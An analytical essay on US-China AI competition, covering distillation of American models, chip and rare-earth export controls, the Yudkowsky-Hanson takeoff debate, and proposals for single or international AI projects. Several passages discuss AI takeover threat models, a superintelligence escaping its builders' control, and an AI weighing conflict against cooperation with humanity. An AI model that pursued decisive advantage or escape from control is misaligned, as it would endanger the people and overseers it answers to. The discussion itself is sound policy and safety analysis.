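ChinaTalk mainly examines how much of China's progress depends on America's, relying on estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

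Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling puts a laboratory a little over three months ahead. A laboratory that lost half its computers would fall back by about the same amount. The estimate for distillation is less certain because there is little evidence on how much copying helps.

ChinaTalk compares followers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, and thinks distillation is only part of what they gain. They also read about methods that already work, and they buy training tasks and specialist data months after the leaders do, at a fraction of the price. American companies say their models are being distilled on an enormous scale. They attribute one campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude, concentrated on software engineering, to the Chinese company Alibaba.

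Hanson predicted in 2008 that leaks would keep competitors close together, and this is a large leak, but it runs mostly from American laboratories to Chinese ones. American laboratories do pick up Chinese ideas for saving computing power, but they could manage without them. Without American models to learn from, the Chinese laboratories would apparently be about twice as far behind. This dependence is one-sided, and the American laboratories can try to end it.

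Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data such customers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. A model's reasoning is easier to hide than its work. A programmer who uses Claude can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and another company can train on that record and run its own checks on the resulting code.

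### Signs of consolidation

A cloud company that designs its own processors no longer needs to buy them all from Nvidia. Google has used its own since 2015, and Amazon has its Trainium line. OpenAI announced a design with Broadcom in October 2025 after 18 months of joint work, with the first deliveries due in late 2026. These companies still rely on TSMC to make their chips. In-house designs therefore weaken Nvidia's position but leave TSMC's at least as strong, since firms that used to buy from Nvidia, TSMC's biggest customer, are now TSMC customers too.

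Chinese companies are attempting more because they want chips that no American firm designed. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes Zhipu's February 2026 model of that name as the strongest open-weight model for coding up to then, and notes that it does this on domestic hardware. The model scored 146.5 on Epoch's index when the best American models were near 156, a gap of about eight months' progress. The domestic chips did not prevent Zhipu from competing, but we can't tell from one model whether China can make enough of them.

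Companies are also buying others next to them in the supply chain. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. If Nvidia keeps that promise, little will change for developers, but the main seller of AI chips will own the main public library of models and can see which rival chips people run them on.

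SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor, a program that helps people write code using models from several laboratories. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor can still use other companies' models, so losing OpenAI's would be inconvenient but would not put it out of business. The announcement shows how a laboratory treats a customer once a competitor owns it. Laboratories that bought from and sold to anybody in 2024 have begun to consider who they are dealing with.

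The strongest models have become harder to get as well. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public, so that they could find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Even Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

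There are decent safety reasons for all of these decisions, but the decisions also let a few chosen partners use a tool for weeks or months while their competitors can't. If the delays grow, public scores will become a less reliable measure of who is ahead.

### Scoring the 2008 forecasts

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks the debate's testable predictions against the fifteen years that followed and concludes that Hanson did a little better. It was written when GPT-4 was new, so the last column below updates the record to 2026.

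| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | A small team could | A large industry with customers | A large industry |
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights | Hardware, accumulated content and many small improvements | Mostly scale and small improvements |
| Do designs converge? | Rival designs stay incompatible | They settle on a standard | Nearly everyone uses the Transformer, a type of neural network |
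| Can one system use what another learned? | Barely | Yes, once designs converge | Yes, by copying answers, but rarely by copying inner workings |
| How general are the systems? | One mind does many things | Many specialised tools come first | Very general |
| AI or brain emulation first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI |
| Does typing in facts by hand work? | No | Promising | No |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, and he expected around ten insights to separate the AI of the day from something superhuman. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months, and according to the review, this growth was nearly always the key to better performance. Somebody who believed Yudkowsky would not have predicted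 that growth, or an industry that plans to spend $725 billion in a year.

Commenters objected that algorithms deserve more credit. A later model can match one ten times its size with a tenth of the training computation, and one commenter suggested that nothing worked below some large minimum of computing, but that above it progress depended mostly on cleverness. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which supports their objection but gives little support to the case for a small team. Most of those savings came from laboratories that could afford to run thousands of experiments, and they came through many small improvements, as Hanson expected.

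The row about learning from each other drew the sharpest disagreement. The review calls Hanson "the clear winner" because developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can even average two image generators and get a sensible result. A commenter replied that averaging is peculiar to that kind of model and that two language models can't merge what they know, but added that one can train on the other's outputs. A second commenter also sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly throw the old model away and train again from scratch. By 2026, training on another model's outputs had become the main way knowledge moves between rival systems, and it perhaps puts China half a year ahead of where it would otherwise be. Yudkowsky was right that the thoughts themselves don't transfer, but Hanson's prediction that others would catch up by copying matters more to whether a leader stays ahead,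 and it has held so far.

It is harder to judge how much an AI needs from human civilisation. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go better than any person without showing it any human games. The review answers that later systems for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned by playing against itself, with some help from its engineers in defining what counted as success. Language models are better evidence for Hanson, because they are the most general systems anyone has built and they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

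A fairer summary in the comments is that short timelines and very general designs favour Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world favour Hanson. That seems about right, but it doesn't settle the main prediction, because both men were arguing about what happens once machines do the research. Correctly describing the years before a takeoff earns a forecaster some trust about the takeoff itself, but perhaps not much, since Yudkowsky always said the rules would change at that point.

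### What changes when AI does the research

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells one of Yudkowsky's arguments that faster minds would speed up chip development. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. If the engineers were minds that ran a million times faster, simple division suggests the next doubling would take about 47 seconds. Astral Codex Ten adds that other inputs would limit progress long before it got that fast. In the current supply chain, TSMC would still have to build the plant, and ASML would still have to ship the machines.

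Paul Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. With the top three companies weeks apart, all of them should reach the mediocre stage at about the same time, and in 2026 they seem to be doing so. This makes it unlikely that one company will automate its research before the others have begun. They may not stay level afterwards, because a small difference in how well each company's AI speeds up its research would compound.

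Trailing companies would also find it harder to keep up with the leaders. Companies now learn from each other by hiring each other's staff, but they can't hire an AI researcher that runs only on a rival's computers. They also buy training tasks from the same outside firms, which a laboratory won't need if its own models can write the tasks. And they study each other's released models. ChinaTalk gives an example in which distillation and similar methods are worth six months to Chinese laboratories, and American laboratories start holding each new model back for an extra six months. The Chinese laboratories then have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the real gap may not shrink at all, even though public scores would show China catching up.

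A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling access to it. At present that is a strong reason to sell, particularly for OpenAI, which has $1.4 trillion of bills to pay. The reason would weaken if an hour of processor time became worth more for research than for serving customers. But to stop selling, OpenAI would have to ask its investors and suppliers to wait for their money, and they could refuse.

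Google depends less on other companies because it designs its own processors, runs its own data centres, and pays for both largely out of advertising revenue. If only one of the three American leaders remained, Google would be the easiest to imagine managing without the other two, and without Nvidia or Microsoft, though it would still order its chips from Taiwan.

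## Whether mutual dependence restrains the parties

American AI laboratories and the Chinese companies that use Nvidia's processors depend on the same Taiwanese chip plants. Some people find this reassuring. They argue that actors who need each other's goods will not try to seize control, since they gain more from trade.

According to this argument, an actor keeps the peace if it expects to gain more from future trade with its partners than from trying to overpower them, given the likely losses and the chance of failure. Both sides must expect this, since one attacker is enough to start a war. Anything that makes future trade less valuable or victory more likely weakens the restraint, even while trade continues.

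### The commercial peace and 1914

Political scientists use the term "commercial peace" for the idea that economic ties between states discourage war. Richard Cobden, a British politician who campaigned for free trade in the nineteenth century, made an early version of the argument, and Norman Angell made another in *The Great Illusion*, shortly before the First World War. *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2011) reviews the reasons supporters give. They argue that war interrupts trade and pushes each side into worse markets, and that a state that can buy iron has less reason to conquer a mine. They also argue that financial ties let a government show it is serious by breaking off something valuable instead of sending troops.

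Studies disagree about whether trade reduces conflict. Several found that countries fight less when trade makes up more of their economies. Others found that conflict reduces trade more than trade reduces conflict, or that the relationship disappears after allowing for factors such as geography. One study of 1870 to 1938 found that trade was associated with more conflict. The political scientist James Morrow also pointed out a theoretical problem: if trade makes one state reluctant to fight, its opponent can be more aggressive.

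Critics usually cite 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite trading heavily with each other. Gartzke and Lupu reply that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were much less integrated into the world economy. Between 1871 and 1913, the closely connected powers of Western Europe generally settled their crises without bloodshed, while crises in the east regularly turned violent. In 1914, alliances drew the western powers into the eastern conflict.

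Britain and Germany had a great deal to lose and fought anyway, because their trade did nothing to restrain allies who had less at stake. This is a reasonable defence of the theory that mutual dependence restrains the parties, but it makes the theory less comforting.

### Trade that a state expects to lose

Realists, who think states care mainly about security, draw the opposite conclusion from dependence. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* summarises their view as being that interdependence means vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland tries to reconcile the two sides. He argues that leaders who expect good trade in future want peace to preserve it, while leaders who expect to lose it may fight, even if they trade heavily now.

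Suppose a state gains $100 billion a year from trade with a rival and discounts the future at 5% a year. If the state is sure the trade will last, the trade is worth about $2 trillion today. If it expects a 45% chance each year that the rival will cut off trade for good, the trade is worth only about $200 billion. Suppose also that a war would cost the state $500 billion and give it a 30% chance of winning $3 trillion. The war is worth $400 billion on average, so the state keeps the peace in the first case and attacks in the second, even though this year's trade is the same in both.

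Copeland tested the theory on two centuries of great-power politics. Responsible Statecraft quotes his finding that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in thirty of forty case periods. That is impressive if the cases are sound, but nobody can observe leaders' expectations directly, and a historian who already knows that a war broke out can usually find evidence in the archives that a minister was worried.

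### Total tech wars

In "Total Tech Wars", a November 2008 post in the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson worried that expecting a fight could cause one. He defined a total war as a conflict in which one side believes that the other is set on complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that any gain for one is a loss for the other. A side that believes this stops cooperating, tolerates little dissent or luxury, and puts everything into growing and fighting. It may not fight for years, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and build weapons only at the end.

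Hanson claimed that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". People can describe competition over almost any technology as a total war, because every large change makes some people richer than others. He thought governments were prone to this mistake, since they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting someone else lead. He hoped that firms with brain emulations would pursue profits and let themselves become interdependent, because they expected other firms to do the same.

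The argument that mutual dependence restrains the parties is partly circular. Dependence is supposed to make them trust each other, but a firm that expects a war won't rely on a rival for its chips. Interdependence can therefore help preserve an existing peace, but it is much less help when the parties already expect to fight.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" and preferred "winner take all", by which he meant a technology that tends to give one actor the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not it takes that option or hurts anyone. He thought this was a fact about the technology that people could not create or remove by talking differently. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you. He also warned that an AI project that announced a plan to take over the world could provoke a harmful conflict even if the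 plan could not work.

They were partly talking about different things. Belief alone can start a fight, as Hanson said, but it can't give anyone the ability to win. In 1914, most European generals believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. They were wrong about the technology of the time, but the war happened anyway.

### Smooth, steep and cliff

In the comments on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky distinguished three possible "tech landscapes". If the landscape is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if the participants share nothing. If it is steep, sharing keeps everyone close together, but when sharing stops, one participant's gains compound until it dominates the others. If it contains cliffs, or if progress is naturally hard to share, somebody will eventually make a discovery that would let it take over, even if everyone shared until that day. A participant could also stop sharing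 early and keep reading what the others publish.

He thought that only the steep landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies. A small game with invented payoffs, in which two projects each choose whether to share or hoard, shows why. Each gets 4 if both share, and 2 on average if both hoard. The landscape changes the payoffs only when one shares and the other hoards.

| Landscape | Payoff to a sharer whose rival hoards | Payoff to a hoarder whose rival shares | Best choice |
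|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 3 | 3 | Share, whatever the rival does |
| Steep | 0 | 3 | Share if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to share |
| Cliff | 0 | 10 | Hoard, whatever the rival does |

On the steep landscape, two projects that trust each other will both share, while two identical projects that distrust each other will both hoard. In either case, each project's belief about the other proves correct. In the other rows, beliefs about the rival don't affect the best choice. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology on the steep landscape and AI on the cliff.

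His conclusion holds for who wins, but not for whether the parties fight. Governments on a smooth landscape can wrongly believe they are near a cliff and attack each other over a prize that doesn't exist.

The cliff might also be less hopeless than the table suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race between states to build superintelligence, assuming that the first to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. It argues that this assumption also makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the data centres first. The builder might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat great powers, and if it kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home. The paper concludes that each state would prefer that all of them hold back, and will race only if it thinks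 others will.

In the game, this means that the payoff for hoarding is really less than 4, not 10, so trust matters again. But the parties would have to agree not to build superintelligence and check that everyone complied, since sharing what they learned wouldn't be enough. The argument also depends on governments believing in the dangers, because a president who is confident of winning safely would still value hoarding at 10.

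Watching how far a laboratory falls behind after it stops learning from the others would help show which landscape AI is on. The gap would level off on a smooth landscape and keep growing on a steep one. A cliff would look like a single advance that is worth more than the usual gap between competitors and that rivals can't use even after reading about it.

The evidence so far is against a cliff. Without American models to learn from, Chinese laboratories would apparently fall only about six months further behind, which fits either a smooth landscape or a mildly steep one. But that estimate comes from a period when people still did most of the research, and a laboratory below a cliff could not measure its height from last year's benchmark scores.

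### Choke points

Mutual dependence restrains both sides only if both would suffer from a break. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, American and European pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to cut off many Iranian banks, and Iran was far more dependent on the network than the reverse.

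A *choke point* is an input so concentrated in one supplier or state that its holder can deny it to others. Its value as a threat depends on how long each side can hold out. If a stoppage would close the importing country's factories within a month but cost the supplying country only some export income, the supplying country can make demands.

A party that controls a choke point also has a reason not to use it. Customers who have never lost their supplies rarely pay for a second source, but many will after one embargo. The threat is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out. This may explain why governments often prefer licensing exports to banning them, since licensing keeps customers aware of the threat while the goods keep moving.

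### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China can each cut off supplies that the other needs. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China produces more than 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors, aircraft engines and military radars, according to Reuters' *China expands rare earths restrictions, targets defense and chips users*.

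After Washington widened its controls on chip technology and equipment in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Shortages soon followed, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it couldn't get rare-earth magnets. China lost sales too, as its magnet exports that month were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

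The American controls also harmed both sides. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed. Chinese laboratories had less computing power and had to look for more abroad.

In October 2025 Beijing went much further, adding five more rare earths to its controls and requiring licences to export the technology for refining them. A product made anywhere in the world could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value (Tom's Hardware, *China's latest round of rare-earth export controls gives the country dominion*, 2025). The United States had used similar rules to control foreign companies' sales of chips to China. *China tightens rare earth export curbs, taking aim at military and chip*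 (Liu, 2025) reported that Beijing would in principle refuse licences to military users, and would decide case by case on advanced chips and on AI with possible military uses.

The United States responded by announcing a 100% tariff and a ban on selling critical software to China. Within weeks, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce, and in November China suspended its new controls for a year. This is the best evidence in this episode that mutual dependence restrains governments, because each had found something the other couldn't replace quickly, and both backed away from a complete break.

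The restraint was limited. The truce kept minerals moving, but neither government slowed its AI programme, and the main chip controls remained. The pauses have also become shorter. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports an extension of only two months, to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives an end date of 27 January for the suspension covering gallium, germanium and antimony, and adds that a ban on exports to American military users is still in force. Washington, meanwhile, announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On Copeland's theory, this is worrying even though trade continues, because a two-month commitment is too short to plan a factory around.

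During these negotiations, on 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department closed a large gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting processors in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. He also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

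Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is tiny for a frontier laboratory. It applies across linked sites, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading its work over several buildings. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knew. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American-owned recipients. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the effect will depend on how many they approve.

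### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

US export controls have certainly increased China's effort to make its own chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators soon began urging companies not to buy the chip. Beijing apparently cared more about protecting the market for domestic designs, such as those used for Zhipu's GLM-5, than about getting the most computing power that year. But China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the effort.

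The US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Progress elsewhere is slow because Chinese firms also lead in refining equipment, and Beijing's October rules covered more than twenty types of it. Manufacturers must also test and approve any new supplier's materials before using them.

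Neither country is close to self-sufficiency. If the rental estimates are right, China was becoming more dependent on foreign data centres until the November rule, which came four years after the first controls. That suggests an embargo makes a country want independence long before it can achieve it.

### When a partner becomes replaceable

A supplier loses most of its power to restrain a country once that country can replace it. The political scientist Han Dorussen similarly expected ordinary trade to have less effect on conflict when the parties can easily find other markets. Advanced AI or brain emulation could make whole populations replaceable.

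In the 2008 debate, Shulman argued that the usual selfish reasons for treating outsiders decently, such as being able to trade with them or tax them, disappear when their labour is "worth less than a subsistence wage". Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $1, and the person needs $3 an hour to live. An employer might still hire the person, but not for more than $1. The principle of comparative advantage implies that even a much weaker producer has something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the producer can live on what it earns. Horses and mules could still pull carts in 1960, but their number in the United States had fallen to about 3 million, from over 20 million around 1915.

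The principle also assumes that the stronger party has to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that you don't have to pay people if you can force them to work or take what they own. Being useful doesn't always protect a weak group either. Shulman noted that most genocides of the previous century had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority.

Hanson thought Shulman was assuming a war that might never happen. He thought people could live comfortably off their investments without selling labour. That is possible only if somebody is willing and able to enforce those people's property rights against the owners of the machines. Shulman expected a dominant group to disarm everyone else before it considered anything worse, and he accepted that altruistic reasons for restraint would remain.

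Replaceable people might still be safe for a while if attacking them were risky. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, has less motive to try, because it compares what it expects from conflict with what it expects from cooperation. In the earlier example, halving the chance of victory from 30% to 15% turns an expected gain of $400 billion into an expected loss of $50 billion. The restraint then comes from the other side's ability to resist and has little to do with trade.

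The most dangerous time may come before either country can fully replace what it buys from the other. China's control of magnets gives it more leverage before the new American factory opens than after, and America's control of advanced chips will give it much less leverage if Chinese plants catch up with TSMC. Each government can see the other building a substitute, so each has a reason to use its leverage while it lasts, and less to gain from waiting than current trade would suggest.

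## Single projects, past and proposed

Governments can try to slow an AI race by withholding chips or minerals, and they could try to end it by having the leading developers work on one project. Katzke and Futerman report that in November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for the United States to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

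In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that rising training costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. They disagree with people who expect a single project whatever governments do because each generation of models costs more to train than the last. If training costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for the resulting AI, two companies that split the market can both make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies. A single Western project would therefore probably need a government to merge the companies or close all but one of them.

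### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme had one commander from September 1942, General Leslie Groves of the US Army, so it was a single project. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to *The Manhattan Project*, which compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. About 17% of the workers left each month, so the wartime total was much higher, at roughly half a million people, or one American in 250. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000, which is close to the number hired by the end of 1946.

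The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge accounted for more than 60% of the roughly $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for about 4%. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge. About two-thirds of the uranium came from one mine in the Belgian Congo, and Britain sent scientists who had begun studying the bomb earlier than the Americans. The project therefore needed many suppliers, but few of them could have refused the army during the war.

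Secrecy worked less well than the Manhattan Project's managers thought. Security officers recorded more than 1,500 leaks. Officials who wrote an internal history in 1944 still believed that foreign spies had not obtained any substantial amount of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had come with the British scientists, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, offered to spy for the Soviets that November. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Hall's data on implosion (squeezing plutonium until it explodes) supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs provided. Six days after bombing Hiroshima, the US government itself published a general technical account of the project.

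The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) describes it as similar to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The Soviets had the main design by 1945, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and put about 600,000 people to work. Someone who steals an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets the finished product and only needs enough chips to run it. An AI project that leaked as badly as the Manhattan Project would probably not keep a four-year lead.

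A junior partner in a joint project can lose access to the work, as Britain did. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic collaboration after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped it. Britain had supplied scientists and early research, but the factories were in America, and it could not enforce the agreement. It had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

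### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA, was closer to a coalition. The US government launched it in October 1990 and planned to spend $3 billion over 15 years. Twenty laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China eventually took part. They had separate managers and funders, but they divided the genome among themselves and agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours.

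In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a rival company, soon named Celera, which they said would sequence the human genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database. It broke the whole genome into millions of fragments, read them, and used computers to work out how they fitted together. The public laboratories first mapped larger pieces and then sequenced each piece separately, which was slower but less likely to go wrong.

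The competition made the consortium hurry. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the main British laboratory within days, and the consortium moved its deadline for a rough draft to the spring of 2000. Both sides announced their drafts at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them the following February.

Celera and the public consortium, which both sequenced the human genome, were not fully independent. Celera read each part of the genome about five times on average, then added public data equivalent to about three more readings. The consortium couldn't use Celera's data because the company restricted access to it. Leaders of the consortium later argued that Celera's draft had depended on theirs, while Celera's scientists maintained that their method worked by itself. Another division of Celera's parent company sold both sides many of their sequencing machines.

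The public genome project and Celera each spent about $300 million on a draft of the human genome. People sometimes claim that Celera did for $300 million what the government did for $3 billion, but this unfairly compares the cost of Celera's draft with that of the whole public project. The public total, about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, also paid for years of mapping, new technology and work on other species. The public project went on to complete an accurate version of the human genome in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule, whereas Celera stopped at the draft.

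Two projects with a shared supplier sequenced the human genome, and neither gained much power from it. Customers wouldn't pay Celera much for data similar to what they could download for free, and in 2005 it gave its human data to a public database. But the economist Heidi Williams estimated that Celera's temporary control of some genes reduced later research and product development on them by 20% to 30%.

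The 24-hour rule did the most to prevent a monopoly, but it would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because a consortium that thought its models were dangerous could not publish them every day. The race to sequence the genome also ended once somebody had published the sequence, whereas an AI developer that reaches one level of capability can start on the next.

### Designs for an AI project

Proposals for AI borrow from these cases and from two international bodies: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites.

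| Design | Members | Votes | Ownership | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | The US government and the companies it merges or hires | None for other countries | Undecided, from contracts to nationalisation | US law at home, chip controls and perhaps sabotage abroad |
| CERN model | States that choose to join | One per state | Members jointly | CERN has no power to stop outsiders |
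| Intelsat model | Nine founding states, then other states and large companies | Weighted by investment, with 52% for the US | Shareholders | A ban on large training runs elsewhere, and loss of AI trade for countries that break it |
| One body for pre-training | One chartered body, with many firms as its customers | Not specified | The body owns the basic models and firms sell their own versions | A legal duty to share models |
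| Global project after a halt | Ideally every state that could build frontier AI | Not specified | Members jointly | Monitoring of chips and a ban on all other advanced development |

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a US national project that races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they dislike the idea. Their risk ratings are judgments rather than calculations. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low, because few people could get hold of the models, and the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of permanent dictatorship or something similar as high.

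Such a project would start with private companies already doing the work, whereas no American company was building a bomb in 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money, about a twentieth of what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A government would probably find it easier to take over existing laboratories than to build one that could outspend them.

Katzke and Futerman think that spying leaves a national project with no good outcome. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears. If it can't, it may attack before the project finishes. They also explain how a careful government could decide to race anyway. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10% risk.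 Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision without anyone becoming more cautious or generous.

In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

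CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the organization to make its results generally available. These rules suit particle physics and would let countries without a leading laboratory take part in AI research. But an AI project that followed these rules would publish its most dangerous methods. The United States, which isn't a member of CERN, would also have to accept a vote equal to the smallest participant's.

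Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if there must be one project, it could be limited to safety tests and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. People would still have a choice of products, but every company would depend on one supplier. A normal company that stops selling loses its customers to a rival, but only a rule would keep this project sharing its models, and the project or the government might change that rule.

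Barnett and Scher want governments first to build the means to monitor and shut down frontier AI development, and then to halt it until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which might take decades. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed instead that only one institution in the world, a multinational consortium called MAGIC, be allowed to develop advanced AI. They leave aside how to persuade governments to agree, which is the hardest part.

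A halt also needs a plan for lifting it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed-term cap on the computing power used to train a model, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The agreement would leave every laboratory with its present owner, so it would restrain many projects rather than merge them into one.

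### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan copies Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded it in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. The founders based votes on estimated telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%, and guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American consent plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever.

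COMSAT, an American company, managed Intelsat's satellite network and hired other firms to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. In agreements that took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a 40% limit on its share of the votes. The members privatised the organisation in 2001.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. The United States wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing an American system would have undermined that aim. But the members never had to share anything that might decide a war, as advanced AI probably would, because armed forces had their own satellites.

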